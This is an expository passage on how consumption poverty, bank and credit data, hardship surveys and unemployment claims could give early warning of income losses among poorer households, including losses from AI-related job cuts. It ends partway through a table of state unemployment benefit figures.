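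## Spending, consumption poverty and household debt

Income statistics measure what a household receives, which can differ considerably from its standard of living. A family whose pay stops for three months may cover the rent from savings and eat as before. Many poverty researchers therefore prefer to measure consumption, the value of the food, housing, transport and other things a household uses.

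Han, Meyer and Sullivan (2023), in *Annual Report on U.S. Consumption Poverty*, argue that annual income does not reflect a family's savings, its ability to borrow, or whether it owns its home and car. Surveys also miss much of the income from benefits, and the poorest families seem to report their spending more accurately than their income. Hardship is worse among families with low consumption than among families with low income. Kearney and Sullivan (2025), in *Beyond the Myths*, add that when Medicaid covers a large hospital bill, a family has more money for food and rent even though its income has not changed.

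In 2025 the fifth of US households with the lowest incomes reported an average of $18,125 in pre-tax income and spent $37,935, according to BLS's *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). Card debt explains little of this gap. The gap totals about $550 billion a year for the whole group, while card balances across all US households grew by only $52 billion in the year to September 2026 (Bragg, *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living*, 2026). Unreported income and benefits probably account for more of the gap, along with students and retired people who live on savings.

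### How savings and credit delay the signal

Households smooth their consumption when they use savings or credit to keep spending steady while their income changes. Suppose the family of the clerk in the earlier example had been spending all of its $50,000 disposable income, about $4,170 a month. To keep spending that much after she loses her job, it would need $833 a month from savings or credit for the six months she draws unemployment benefits, and $1,750 a month after that.

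With $8,500 of savings and unused credit, the family could keep spending at its old level for eight months, ignoring interest. Its consumption would then drop by 42% in a single month. If the family had nothing to draw on, its consumption would drop by 20% as soon as she lost her job. The average card borrower owes $6,678, so many families have already used some of their credit.

Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment*, followed the bank accounts of JPMorgan Chase customers who received unemployment benefits. Spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 6% at the start of unemployment, by less than 1% a month while the benefits lasted, and by about 12% in the month they ended. The end date was predictable, but most families had not saved enough for it.

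*The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance* (Gruber, 1997) estimated that food spending fell by about 7% when the head of a household lost a job, and would have fallen by 22% without unemployment insurance.

Spending should fall quickly when cooks and cleaners lose income if they have no savings and don't qualify for benefits. Clerical workers are among the better-paid earners in lower-income households, so their families may be able to keep up their spending for longer.

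### Building a consumption poverty rate

Meyer and Sullivan calculate consumption poverty from the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for BLS. Interviewers ask each household up to four times, at three-month intervals, what it spent over the previous three months. A separate sample of households keeps a two-week diary of small purchases.

Spending and consumption differ most for cars and homes. A family that buys a $12,000 car spends the money at once but uses the car for years, so Meyer and Sullivan replace the purchase price with an estimate of what a year's use is worth. A retired woman who has paid off her mortgage spends little on housing but still has a home, so they count the rent she could charge for it. If she spends $13,000 a year on other things and her house would rent for $9,000 a year, her consumption is $22,000. Meyer and Sullivan leave out pension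 contributions, education and medical bills, which do not add directly to a family's current standard of living.

They then compare each family's consumption with a poverty line that depends on its size and make-up. To set the line, they choose a base year and scale the line until consumption poverty in that year equals the official poverty rate. With 2015 as the base year, both rates are 13.5% in 2015 by construction. In other years the line moves with prices:

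line this year = line last year × (1 + CPI inflation − 0.008)

Meyer and Sullivan subtract 0.8 percentage points a year from measured inflation because they judge that the consumer price index overstates it. The official poverty line for a couple with two children rose from $8,351 in 1980 to $29,678 in 2022. With the correction, it would have reached $20,430.

### What the gap with the official rate means

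Kearney and Sullivan estimate that consumption poverty fell from 13% in 1980, their base year, to 2.4% in 2023, while the official rate fell from 13% to 11.1%. On the same basis, a version of the Supplemental Poverty Measure fell to 6.1%. They conclude that poverty has fallen sharply and that the official rate does not show this because it leaves out benefits that have grown. They attribute much of the gap between 6.1% and 2.4% to people reporting a shrinking share of their income to interviewers.

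The evidence for a large fall in poverty is strong, but the 2.4% rate does not mean that poverty has almost disappeared. Kearney and Sullivan call that level an artefact of the base year. With 2023 as the base year, both measures would show 11.1% for that year and much higher rates in the past. Han and colleagues, using 2015 as the base year, found consumption poverty of 6.0% in 2022, against an official rate of 11.5%.

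The price correction is also debatable. Kearney and Sullivan cite Jaravel's estimate that prices for the poorest fifth rose about 0.4 points a year faster than the overall index. Adding that to Han and colleagues' correction would raise the 2022 poverty line from $20,430 to about $24,000, putting more families below it. Kearney and Sullivan use an index that rises faster than Han and colleagues' corrected one, and argue that allowing for both biases would slightly increase the decline in poverty they find.

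Much of this dispute doesn't affect an early warning, which depends on recent changes. The Great Recession, which began in December 2007, shows how consumption poverty changes when jobs disappear. These are Han and colleagues' rates for people aged 18 to 64, with 2015 as the base year.

| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After-tax income poverty | 12.3% | 13.2% | 13.5% | 14.3% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
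| Consumption poverty | 13.6% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 15.7% | 14.9% | 14.5% |

Income poverty rose in 2008, but consumption poverty fell that year and then rose by 2.9 percentage points over the next two years. Sampling noise could explain part of this pattern, which would also appear if families drew on savings and credit for a year and then ran out.

Income was a misleading measure of hardship after the pandemic. After-tax income poverty rose from 7.8% in 2021 to 11.0% in 2022, the largest one-year increase on record, because relief payments had ended. Consumption poverty kept falling, partly because families had saved some of those payments. The Census Bureau had also counted some tax credits as 2021 income although families received them in 2022, which exaggerated the increase in income poverty.

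### Why the spending survey is too slow

BLS published the 2025 spending data on 29 October 2026, ten months after the year ended. A fall in poor families' spending that began on 1 July 2025 would have first appeared in this release, sixteen months later. Researchers then need more time to calculate the consumption poverty rate. This rate is not an official statistic, but *Building a Consumption Poverty Measure* (2022) tested a version based on a federal working group's recommendations.

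The sample is also small and shrinking. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 63.5% of eligible households completed interviews in early 2016, but only 40.0% did in early 2025. The number of interviews per quarter fell from about 6,400 to 4,600, so only about 900 now come from the bottom fifth. Part of the decline reflects budget cuts, which led BLS to stop pursuing some households for a final interview if they had not answered before. The diary survey's response rate was 40.2% in 2024, according to *2024 Estimation Response Rates for CE's Interview and Diary Surveys* (Krieger 2025). Recent research has not found that nonresponse biases the interview survey's spending estimates for all households, but it could still bias estimates for poor ones.

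With 4,600 households in each of two quarters a year apart, a consumption poverty rate of 6% would have to rise by about 1 percentage point, or a sixth, for the change to be statistically significant. With a poverty line based on 1980, the rate is 2.4% and would have to rise by more than a quarter, to about 3.0%. So few people fall below this lower line that the rate is a poor way to detect change. Pooling four quarters would reduce the noise but delay detection.

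The 2025 federal shutdown damaged the data for the months when an effect might have begun. A household interviewed in October would have reported its spending for July, August and September, so losing the October and November interviews also removed data for the summer. BLS's *The impact of the 2025 federal lapse in appropriations* estimates that spending reports fell by about 66% for August and September and 33% for July and October. BLS compensated by giving each remaining August and September report three times its normal weight, which restores the totals but makes them noisier. The public files do not include this adjustment, so anyone calculating consumption poverty for 2025 has to apply it themselves.

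Consumption poverty is useful for checking, a year or two later, whether a fall in income lowered living standards, but it can't serve as an early warning.

### Bank and card data

Banks record spending on the day it happens, and they have millions of customers, so sampling noise is rarely a problem. The JPMorganChase Institute and the Bank of America Institute both publish research based on their customers' accounts. Bank of America splits its spending figures by the same income thirds as its pay figures and can report on a month's spending within weeks.

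Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard, built a public economic tracker in 2020 from the records of card processors, payroll firms and other companies. The card data don't include cardholders' incomes, so the tracker sorts cardholders by the average income of their ZIP code. The group found that in spring 2020 people in rich areas cut their spending sharply, mostly on services such as restaurants, and that businesses in those areas then laid off many low-paid workers.

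If layoffs of office workers had the same effect, a fall in restaurant spending in rich neighbourhoods might give an earlier warning than any change in poor households' accounts.

Average spending by income group, the usual form in which these data are published, is not very sensitive to job losses. Suppose 5% of households in a bank's lower-income group lose a job. If each cuts its spending by 6%, as in Ganong and Noel's study, the group's average falls by 0.3%. Even when their benefits have run out and they are spending about a fifth less, the average is down by only 1%. Card totals also include price rises. With inflation at 3.7%, the group's spending might still grow by 2.7%, which would be easy to mistake for a mild slowdown.

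If a bank sorts customers by their current income, average spending in its lower-income group can rise when a job loss forces a household to cut back. Suppose the group consists of ten households that each spend $2,000 a month. A clerk loses her job, her family cuts its spending from $3,000 to $2,800, and the bank moves it into this group. Average spending in the group rises to about $2,070, although no household is spending more. The bank can avoid this composition effect by sorting customers by their income from a year earlier.

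A better approach is to follow individual customers, as Ganong and Noel did. A bank could publish the share of lower-income customers whose pay deposits have stopped for two months, and how much those customers are spending compared with a year earlier. This would track the affected families separately instead of averaging them with everyone else.

Bank data miss many of the poorest people. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found that 4.2% of US households had no bank account in 2023, and the share was much higher among the poorest. Bank data also miss benefits paid onto prepaid cards and rent paid in cash. When a customer moves their main account to another bank, it looks the same as a job loss in the first bank's data. Grouping people by ZIP code misclassifies poor families who live in rich areas. If a bank's mix of customers stays stable, these gaps matter less for tracking changes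 at that bank than for estimating how many families are in trouble.

### Late payments in 2026

Debt records cover customers of many lenders. The New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026) uses an anonymised, nationally representative sample of credit reports from Equifax, a credit bureau. Each report comes out about six weeks after the quarter ends.

In the third quarter of 2026, 5% of household debt was delinquent, or behind on payments, up from 4.7% in the second. More car loans and mortgages were newly delinquent, according to *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026), although the overall level of delinquency was similar to that before the pandemic.

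Over the year, 10.3% of credit card balances in the lowest-income neighbourhoods became seriously delinquent (at least 90 days late), compared with 4.4% in the richest. The national rate was 6.9%, slightly lower than in the previous quarter but well above the 5.2% before the pandemic.

AI probably doesn't explain most of this gap. *A Look at the Wider Divide in Credit Card Delinquency by Income* (Lee, Mangrum and colleagues, 2026) uses the same credit panel, and EconoTimes' *New York Fed links wider credit card distress gap to pandemic lending* (2026) summarises its results. Delinquency rose most sharply between 2022 and 2024. Early in the pandemic, lenders had eased their standards and given more new cards to people in poorer neighbourhoods. The median credit score of people receiving new cards fell from 699 in 2017–19 to 688 in 2020–22. The later scores probably overstated borrowers' ability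 to repay, because payment relief had kept some missed payments off their records.

Those cards contributed heavily to the serious delinquencies of 2023 and early 2024. But Lee and colleagues think economic conditions, including higher prices, higher interest rates and the end of pandemic support, explain most of the rise. They expect new delinquencies to keep falling unless there is an economic shock, so a renewed rise in the poorest neighbourhoods would be more informative than today's high level.

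Age groups can mislead in the same way. Borrowers under 30 had the highest rate of card debt newly becoming 90 days late, but newer cards have always been the most likely to fall overdue, and young people tend to have newer cards. So the high rate alone doesn't show that AI is hurting young people's first jobs.

Student loans are an even weaker signal. The share at least 90 days late rose from 9.6% at the end of 2025 to 10.9% in the third quarter of 2026, but borrowers were still adjusting to resuming payments after a long pause.

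Mortgages have given a more useful signal. KSL's *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025* (2026), a Reuters report, describes delinquencies rising most in low-income areas where the labour market was getting worse. We would expect this pattern if lost work were causing missed payments, but it would look the same whether or not AI had caused the job losses. Mortgage data also exclude renters, who make up a large share of poor households.

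### How borrowing hides harm

Rising debt is hard to interpret because a family may borrow when its income has fallen or when it feels secure enough to buy a sofa. Card balances reached a record $1.29 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, but they had grown by only 4.2% in a year, barely faster than prices. If worried lenders cut credit limits, balances can fall while families' finances get worse.

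Late payments are clearer evidence of trouble, but they come after households have run out of credit. Suppose a worker with no savings and no benefits loses his job on 1 January and misses a card payment on 1 February. He is 30 days late in early March, so he appears as newly delinquent in the report published in mid-May, four and a half months after losing his job. He becomes seriously delinquent in May, which would appear in the mid-August report.

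Suppose another worker loses her job on the same day, draws benefits for six months, then lives on savings and credit for three more. If she misses her first payment on 1 October, she becomes seriously delinquent at the end of December and appears in the mid-February report, more than thirteen months after losing her job. The same report would also be the first to count her as newly delinquent, because she reaches 30 days past due in the same quarter.

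The best debt measure for early warning is the share of loans newly 30 days late in the poorest neighbourhoods. Comparisons by credit score need care because the New York Fed switched scoring systems in its reports at the start of 2026.

Credit reports also leave out people who have never borrowed from a mainstream lender. Unpaid rent and power bills usually do not appear until a landlord or utility passes the debt to a collection agency.

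Credit bureau data have also missed most pay-later loans, which split a purchase into a few instalments, because lenders have historically reported few of them. A family can therefore be behind on several of these loans while its credit report shows every payment on time. In the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances, 15% of adults had used a pay-later loan in 2024, and about a quarter of those users had paid late, up from 18% a year earlier.

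## Surveys of household hardship

Surveys can detect hardship that financial records miss. Credit records leave out most overdue rent, and bank statements don't show skipped meals. Researchers ask whether a lack of money has caused anyone in the household to miss meals, fall behind on rent, leave a power bill unpaid or put off seeing a doctor.

In its main food question, the Census Bureau asks respondents which of four statements best describes their household's past seven days, so they don't have to add up a year's income to answer. The statements range from having enough of the kinds of food the household wanted to often not having enough to eat. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, explains that a household counts as "food insufficient" if it sometimes or often did not have enough to eat.

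Suppose a cleaner lost half her shifts at the start of September 2026, and her family ran short of food later that month. If the Census Bureau had picked her address for its survey, her answer could have counted in the results it released on 12 November. Her family's lower income would not affect the official annual figures until September 2027.

Many poor families would miss a meal or a rent payment soon after losing income. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) reports that four in ten adults with incomes below $50,000 could not cover a $100 emergency from savings alone. A clerk's family with savings and unused credit might not miss either for months.

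### The main US surveys

The Census Bureau launched the Household Pulse Survey in April 2020 to follow the pandemic's effects on households in near real time. The survey drew a sample of a million households for each round and invited them by email and text message to answer online (Fields, Childs and Logan, *Household Pulse Survey*, 2022).

The survey has changed form twice since then. According to the Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement A*, a filing to the White House budget office, the bureau ended the original version in September 2024 and moved the questions to a panel of households that it paid to answer repeatedly. It relaunched the survey in January 2025 as the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS). In March 2026 it replaced the panel with a new sample for each round and stopped paying participants. The questionnaire also covers the use of AI at work, but those questions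 identify people who use AI and may miss people who have lost work to it.

HTOPS results came out slowly at first, although the survey was meant to be fast. The Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) announced the April 2025 results in March 2026, eleven months after the survey, and the June 2025 results followed a month later. The new design was partly a response to these delays, and releases have become much quicker. Interviews for the latest round ran from 9 September to 12 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New HTOPS Data on Employment, Housing and Mental Health* (2026), and the results came out a month later.

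The Federal Reserve surveys adults about their finances each autumn, and the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, runs its Well-Being and Basic Needs Survey each December. The latest Urban Institute results are in *Food Insecurity Remained High in 2025, As Safety Net Cuts Loom* (2026). The table also includes the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) food security survey, which has ended. Its last report was *Household Food Security in the United States in 2024* (Rabbitt, Reed-Jones and colleagues, 2025).

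| Survey | Frequency and status | Latest sample | Publication lag | Latest food figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTOPS | Every two months, experimental | About 136,000 addresses, with a 10% response expected | 1 month | About 13% of households short of food in the past week (June 2025) |
| Federal Reserve | Every autumn | Nearly 13,000 adults | 6½ months | 8% of adults in families sometimes or often short of food (October 2025) |
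| Urban Institute | Every December | Several thousand adults | 3 months | 24.2% of adults in households that were food insecure in the past year (December 2025) |
| USDA | Every December until 2024, then cancelled | 32,719 households | 12 months for the last report | 13.7% of households food insecure in 2024 |

The food figures differ far more than the wording of the questions can explain. FRAC notes that running short of food is closer in severity to what the USDA calls very low food security, which affected 5.4% of households at some time in 2024. A one-week figure should be lower than a full-year figure, yet the HTOPS figure was more than twice as high. This may be partly because people admit more to a web page than to an interviewer, and partly because different people answer each survey. It is safest to compare a survey with its own earlier rounds, as long as the method has stayed the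 same.

### The end of the food security survey

In 1982 US unemployment reached nearly 11%, but the number of people on food stamps hardly changed. Food banks reported soaring demand, the Reagan administration denied that hunger was a serious problem, and no government data could settle the dispute. *Trump scraps the nation's most comprehensive food insecurity report* (Roof, 2025) traces the food security survey back to that dispute. A presidential task force called for better measures of hunger, a 1990 law required a plan for them, and the first survey took place in 1995.

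The Census Bureau added the questions to its monthly jobs survey, usually in December. Interviewers asked every household ten questions about the previous 12 months, and asked households with children eight more. The questions ranged from whether people had worried that food would run out to whether they had gone a whole day without eating. Households that said yes to at least three questions were classified as food insecure. Those that said yes to at least six, or at least eight if they had children, were classified as having very low food security.

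The last report, published in December 2025, put food insecurity at 13.7% of households in 2024, or 18.3 million. The rate had been 13.5% in 2023 and 12.8% in 2022, and Rabbitt and colleagues found neither difference statistically significant. The sample of 32,719 households was more than twice the expected HTOPS sample, yet it was too small to confirm a rise of almost a percentage point in two years.

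USDA (2025) had already announced, on 20 September 2025, that it was ending the reports, which it called "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous". It argued that food insecurity had stayed virtually unchanged although spending on SNAP (food stamps) had grown by over 87% between 2019 and 2023. It said that it had more timely and accurate data, but did not name any.

The claim about the trend is wrong. The food insecurity rate was 10.5% in 2019, fell to 10.2% in 2021 and reached 13.5% in 2023, a rise of more than a quarter over the years the USDA chose. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Cancels Food Insecurity Report* makes this point, and adds that the survey had run for decades under presidents of both parties. Congress had passed large cuts to SNAP two months before the cancellation, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP) suggested that the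 administration did not want to risk measuring the results.

The complaint about politics has more substance. *The End of the Food Security Supplement in the Current Population Survey* (Rachidi and Gundersen, 2026), a report for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, shows how campaigners and politicians have misused the figures. In 2024, 19.5% of children lived in food-insecure households, which some people misreport as one child in five going hungry. But only 5.9% of children had parents who reported any cut in what the children ate, and 0.9% lived in households where children had very low food security. Rachidi and Gundersen still want the USDA to restore the survey and to put more emphasis on its most severe category.

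They also deny that the survey is redundant. Two other long-running federal surveys include food questions, but their samples are too small for state estimates, and one has no food data for 2004 to 2014. Matthew Rabbitt, who led the final reports, told Douglas that no other survey collects comparable information on children (*Analysis-Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder*, 2026).

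Democrats in Congress have introduced bills to bring back the federal food security survey, including the Food Assurance and Security Act. Maine passed a law in March 2026 requiring its own annual survey and expects a first report by early 2027. Washington State already has a survey, which included 5,717 households in spring 2026, but the University of Washington's *Washington households continue to face food insecurity* says the survey is meant to describe families' experiences and does not estimate a statewide rate. The closest federal replacement is HTOPS. The Census Bureau's *March 2026 HTOPS Household Pulse* (2026) includes tables on both food security and food sufficiency, but the survey is online and about nine in ten invited households are likely not to respond.

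The cancelled food security survey would have been of little use as an early warning. Harm that began in July 2025 would have first appeared in the December interviews, and the results would have been published in September 2026, fourteen months after the harm began. The questions also cover the previous 12 months, which makes it hard to tell when hardship occurred. A family that went hungry in January and recovered by March would still count as food insecure in December.

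The greater loss is a standard for checking faster surveys. Several studies had reported that more than half of college students were food insecure. Rachidi and Gundersen cite a 2021 analysis of the USDA data by Gundersen, which found a rate between 9.1% and 9.9% among full-time students aged 18 to 25 from 2014 to 2018. Researchers cannot check survey data collected after 2024 against the USDA data in this way.

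The break also coincides with the SNAP cuts and the spread of AI. The annual figures are comparable from 2000 to 2024, though comparisons across the 2022 questionnaire change need some caution. If Congress revives the survey in 2027 and the rate has risen to 16%, analysts will not know whether it rose before the SNAP cuts, after them, or steadily over three years as AI spread.

### Three known shocks

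The job losses of 2020 were the first test of the faster surveys. In the Pulse Survey's first round, in late April and early May, about two in five working-age adults expected their household to lose income from work. By July 2021 the share had fallen to about one in seven. A question about expected losses can therefore reveal trouble before earnings fall.

Many researchers predicted that the job losses of 2020 would cause a large rise in food insecurity, but the USDA rate was 10.5% in both 2019 and 2020. The most likely reason is that relief payments and extra unemployment benefits replaced much of the lost income. If governments compensated people who lost work to AI as generously, hardship surveys might show no increase even while market incomes fell sharply.

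The 2021 child tax credit is a cleaner test because the payments had a known start and end. From July to December, the government paid most parents up to $300 a month for each child. In *The Initial Effects of the Expanded Child Tax Credit on Material Hardship*, Parolin, Ananat and colleagues (2021) used the Pulse Survey to compare changes among families who stood to gain different amounts from the payments. They estimated that the first payment reduced food insufficiency among low-income households with children by 7.5 percentage points, or about a quarter. Their paper appeared in September, two months after that payment. Bovell-Ammon and colleagues (2022) found that by July 2022, after the payments had stopped, food insufficiency among households with children had risen by about a quarter relative to households without children.

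Comparing two groups within the same survey removes any bias that affects both equally, which makes a flawed survey much more useful. The comparison requires knowing which families a change affects and when it starts. Analysts knew both for the tax credit, but for AI they would have to guess from people's occupations.

The price surge of 2022 is the closest precedent for harm that headline job-market figures did not show. Unemployment fell that year, but food insecurity rose from 10.2% to 12.8%, the largest annual increase on record outside the Great Recession. In the Federal Reserve's survey, the share of adults doing at least okay financially fell from 78% to 73% and has stayed near that level.

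Consumption poverty, by contrast, kept falling in 2022. Both results could be right, because Meyer and Sullivan's measure counts the value of living in a home and using a car, which does not shrink when groceries become more expensive. A family can therefore stay above the consumption poverty line while cutting back on meals.

A government shutdown delayed SNAP payments in November 2025. Propel (2025), whose app many SNAP recipients use, surveyed 5,785 of its users on 2–4 December. Food insecurity had fallen since November as payments resumed, but families whose payments had been late reported much worse conditions than other respondents. No official survey could have produced that comparison within days. But Propel's users all hold benefit cards, so its surveys miss poor families who do not claim benefits.

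### Who answers online surveys

Low response rates are the greatest weakness of the quick surveys. The Pulse Survey's response rate averaged 6.8% from August 2020 to late 2022, and the Census Bureau's *Week 48 Household Pulse Survey* reports 4.4% for a round in summer 2022. The Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement B* assumes 10% for the 2026 rounds.

The Census Bureau's *Source of the Data and Accuracy of the Household Pulse Survey* reports that, for the February 2025 round, 17.1% of the households first invited had joined the panel and 37.6% of those answered. The overall response rate was therefore only 6.4%, or 6,740 people.

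The people who answered were not typical. The bureau publishes a coverage ratio, which is the number of people a group's respondents represent before the final weighting, divided by the group's true size. A ratio of 1 means the two numbers match.

| Group | Before final weighting | After final weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 18–24 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| No high-school diploma | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 1.59 | 1.00 |

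Even after weighting, the survey represented only 39% of the youngest adults, the group most at risk if AI reduces entry-level hiring. Weighting also assumes that the few respondents without a diploma are like the many nonrespondents without one. It cannot make up for missing the families in the worst trouble if they have lost their internet connection or have no time for a 20-minute questionnaire. People without internet access can answer HTOPS by phone, but they first have to open a letter and make a call.

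Vaccination records provided a rare check on the accuracy of such a survey. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that in May 2021 the Pulse Survey overstated the share of adults with at least one dose by 14 percentage points. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (2023) argues that response rates this low remove the protection against bias that random sampling normally gives. No comparable records exist for hardship, and the survey's estimates of it could be too high or too low.

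The bias can shift when the survey method changes, which can distort trends that a constant bias would leave intact. In the Pulse Survey's first twelve weekly rounds, between about 35% and 44% of working-age adults expected to lose income from work. The share was below 30% in the thirteenth round, which followed a four-week break in which the Census Bureau lengthened each round to nearly two weeks. Unemployment was also falling, so some of the drop was probably real, but that part is hard to separate from the effect of the new method.

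The March 2026 redesign created another break in the series, so HTOPS now has only a few rounds on its current method. Hardship varies over the year with heating bills, school meals and tax refunds, so the best comparison is with the same month a year earlier. The first such comparison will be possible with the March 2027 results.

### Mood and politics

The USDA dismissed its own survey as "subjective", and some hardship questions do depend on feelings. Whether someone worries that food will run out depends partly on temperament, unlike whether they went a whole day without eating. People's opinions of the economy also tend to shift with the party in power.

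Survey questions about a person's own household seem to be much less sensitive to mood than questions about the national economy. In the Federal Reserve's survey, the share of adults who rated the national economy as good or excellent fell by 24 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, to about a quarter. The share who said they themselves were doing at least okay financially fell by only two points, from 75% to 73%.

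The New York Fed added questions about food to its survey of consumer expectations in October 2025 and February 2026. *More people are going hungry now* (2026), from Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, reports that in February 10% of families had missed meals for lack of food, as had nearly 20% of those earning less than $50,000. *Food Insecurity and Consumer Pessimism* (2026), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, links food insecurity with pessimism about the future. Hunger could cause that pessimism, but pessimistic people might also be quicker to report hardship, so surveys of hardship may partly reflect respondents' mood.

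Questions about specific events reduce this problem, but severe events are rare and so harder to track in a small sample. Missed payments are a reasonable compromise. In October 2025, 16% of adults had not paid all their bills in the previous month, about the same as a year earlier. But 23% of renters had been behind on rent at some point in the past year, up from 21% in 2024 and 17% in 2021. Low-income adults also became less likely to say they were doing okay, although the national figure did not change. An early warning should look for changes like these, but the survey results came out in May 2026, more than six months after the interviews.

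### Britain's trackers

The UK has an official food security measure and several faster private ones. Since 2019, the Family Resources Survey, which produces the UK's household income figures, has included questions about food security over the previous 30 days. This period is shorter than the USDA's, so the answers are more current, but the results come out only with the annual income data. The share of people in food-insecure households rose from 7% in 2021–22 to 11% in 2022–23, but the government did not publish the second figure until March 2024.

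The Food Foundation, a charity, detected the rise almost two years earlier. Its online polls showed food insecurity increasing from 8.8% in January 2022 to 13.8% that April, and it published the result in May. Online polls have their own selection problems, and the levels do not match the official ones, but the polls correctly showed an increase.

The consumer group Which? polls about 2,000 adults online each month and asks whether their household has missed a payment such as rent, a loan or an energy bill. If 7% say yes, a change of less than about 1.6 percentage points between months could be due to chance. The poll can therefore show a national surge in missed payments, but a rise confined to clerical workers' families would be too small to stand out.

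### Phone surveys in poorer countries

AI could also reduce incomes in countries that do office work for foreign companies. If a call centre in Manila closes, its staff lose their pay and may stop sending money to relatives in the provinces. Most of the statistics in the earlier sections would be little help there, because many poorer countries run a full household income survey only every few years, and much of their workforce has informal jobs that never appear in payroll records.

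Phone surveys can fill some of the gap. In 2020 the World Bank and national statistics offices began calling households that interviewers had previously visited, so they already knew each family's living conditions and could adjust for those they failed to reach. *Socioeconomic impacts of COVID-19 in low-income countries* (Josephson, Kilic and Michler, 2021) used these calls to estimate that 77% of people in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda lived in households that had lost income. *Falling living standards during the COVID-19 crisis* (Egger, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 surveys from nine countries, with more than 30,000 respondents in total. The share of households reporting a drop in income ranged from 8% to 87%, with a median of 68%.

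Phone surveys are least likely to reach families without a phone or a reliable signal, who are often the poorest. The person who answers is also unlikely to be typical of the household. Brubaker, Kilic and Wollburg (2021) compared phone respondents in several African countries with the general adult population and found that respondents were older, better educated and more often the head of the household. Phone surveys may therefore not reach a daughter who has lost a data-entry job.

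The Philippines, which has a large outsourcing industry and depends heavily on remittances, already has a regular hunger survey. Every quarter, the polling institute Social Weather Stations asks families whether they have gone hungry in the past three months with nothing to eat. The share that had was 8.8% in December 2019, when interviewers visited homes, and 30.7% in September 2020, when they used mobile phones. In November, when home visits had resumed, it was 16.0%. Lockdowns were easing, so hunger may well have fallen, but the change of method makes it impossible to say by how much.

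The survey's size is also a limit. It covers roughly 1,500 families, and outsourcing employs only about 4% of Filipino workers, so perhaps 60 respondents would work in the industry. A survey meant to detect the loss of outsourcing jobs would have to recruit outsourcing workers and the relatives they support before the losses began.

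## Benefit claims and other administrative records

Families that run short of money often apply for help, so benefit agencies learn about many of them without having to find them and persuade them to answer a survey. The records that agencies make in running their programmes, known as administrative data, include benefit claims and payroll tax filings.

These records cover everyone in a programme, so they have no sampling error. A state that pays benefits to 500,000 people can detect a rise of 1,000 and see which counties it came from. Some agencies publish their counts within days.

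The counts are harder to interpret than to collect. A caseload, the number of people receiving a benefit, depends on three things at once:

caseload = people in need × share of them who qualify × share of those who manage to claim

Suppose a million people in a state need help, 60% of them qualify for a benefit, and 70% of those who qualify claim it, so the caseload is 420,000. If the number needing help then rises by 10% while a longer application form cuts the share of qualifying people who claim to 60%, the caseload falls to 396,000. Anyone watching only the total would wrongly conclude that families were doing better.

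### New claims for unemployment benefits

The US government publishes the number of new unemployment insurance claims every Thursday morning, for the week that ended the previous Saturday. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2025), released on 4 December, covered the week to 29 November. The number of people drawing benefits comes out a week later than the number of new claims.

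New unemployment claims are excellent for detecting mass layoffs. In 2020 they jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record of 695,000 from October 1982, according to *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (2026) from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights.

Single weeks can mislead because seasonal adjustment is unreliable around holidays. New claims fell to 181,000 in the week of Thanksgiving 2026, the lowest since May 1969, according to the Associated Press' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). Claims also fell by 27,000 in Thanksgiving week 2025, and the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2024) shows a rise of 17,000 in the week after Thanksgiving 2024. The four-week average, 194,000 in late November 2026, is a safer guide.

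Even the average was very low, which is good evidence that few employers were laying people off but weak evidence about hiring. Brown (2026) notes in *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* that two surveys of service firms pointed to muted hiring in the same month. One firm said its business was growing but it was using AI to cover the extra work.

### Jobless people without benefits

Only 28% of unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance in 2025, according to Chiarenza's *Why don't more out-of-work people receive unemployment insurance?*. The share ranged from 52% in Minnesota to 8% in Florida.

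To qualify for unemployment insurance, a worker must generally have lost a job through no fault of their own, have earned enough over roughly the past year, and be looking for work. *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (Cramer and Nunn, 2026) estimates that 46.1% of unemployed people were eligible in 2024, based on why and for how long they were unemployed. The estimate does not account for past earnings, so the true share is probably lower. In 2023 a worker needed $130 of past earnings to qualify in Hawaii and $8,103 in Arizona. A cashier who earned $150 a week for a year, or $7,800, would have met the earnings requirement in Hawaii but not in Arizona.

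Unemployment insurance rules exclude several groups whom AI might affect early. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* reports that about 1.2 million people went from high school into the labour market in 2024. Almost none of them would have had the work history to claim if they couldn't find a job. The paper adds that most gig workers and other self-employed people aren't covered, because employers' payroll taxes fund the system. People who quit are usually ineligible too. Others have run out of benefits, which last only 12 weeks in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina.

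Many people who might qualify for benefits never apply. Chiarenza describes focus groups with 20 lower-income women in Minneapolis, some of whom feared that applying would put at risk other benefits their families relied on.

In 2025, the count of benefit claims did not track unemployment, as it would if the same share of jobless people always claimed. The table uses state figures from NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* (2026).

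| | Change in unemployment rate, year to December 2025 | Change in people receiving benefits, year to January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oregon | +0.9 points | +17.9% |
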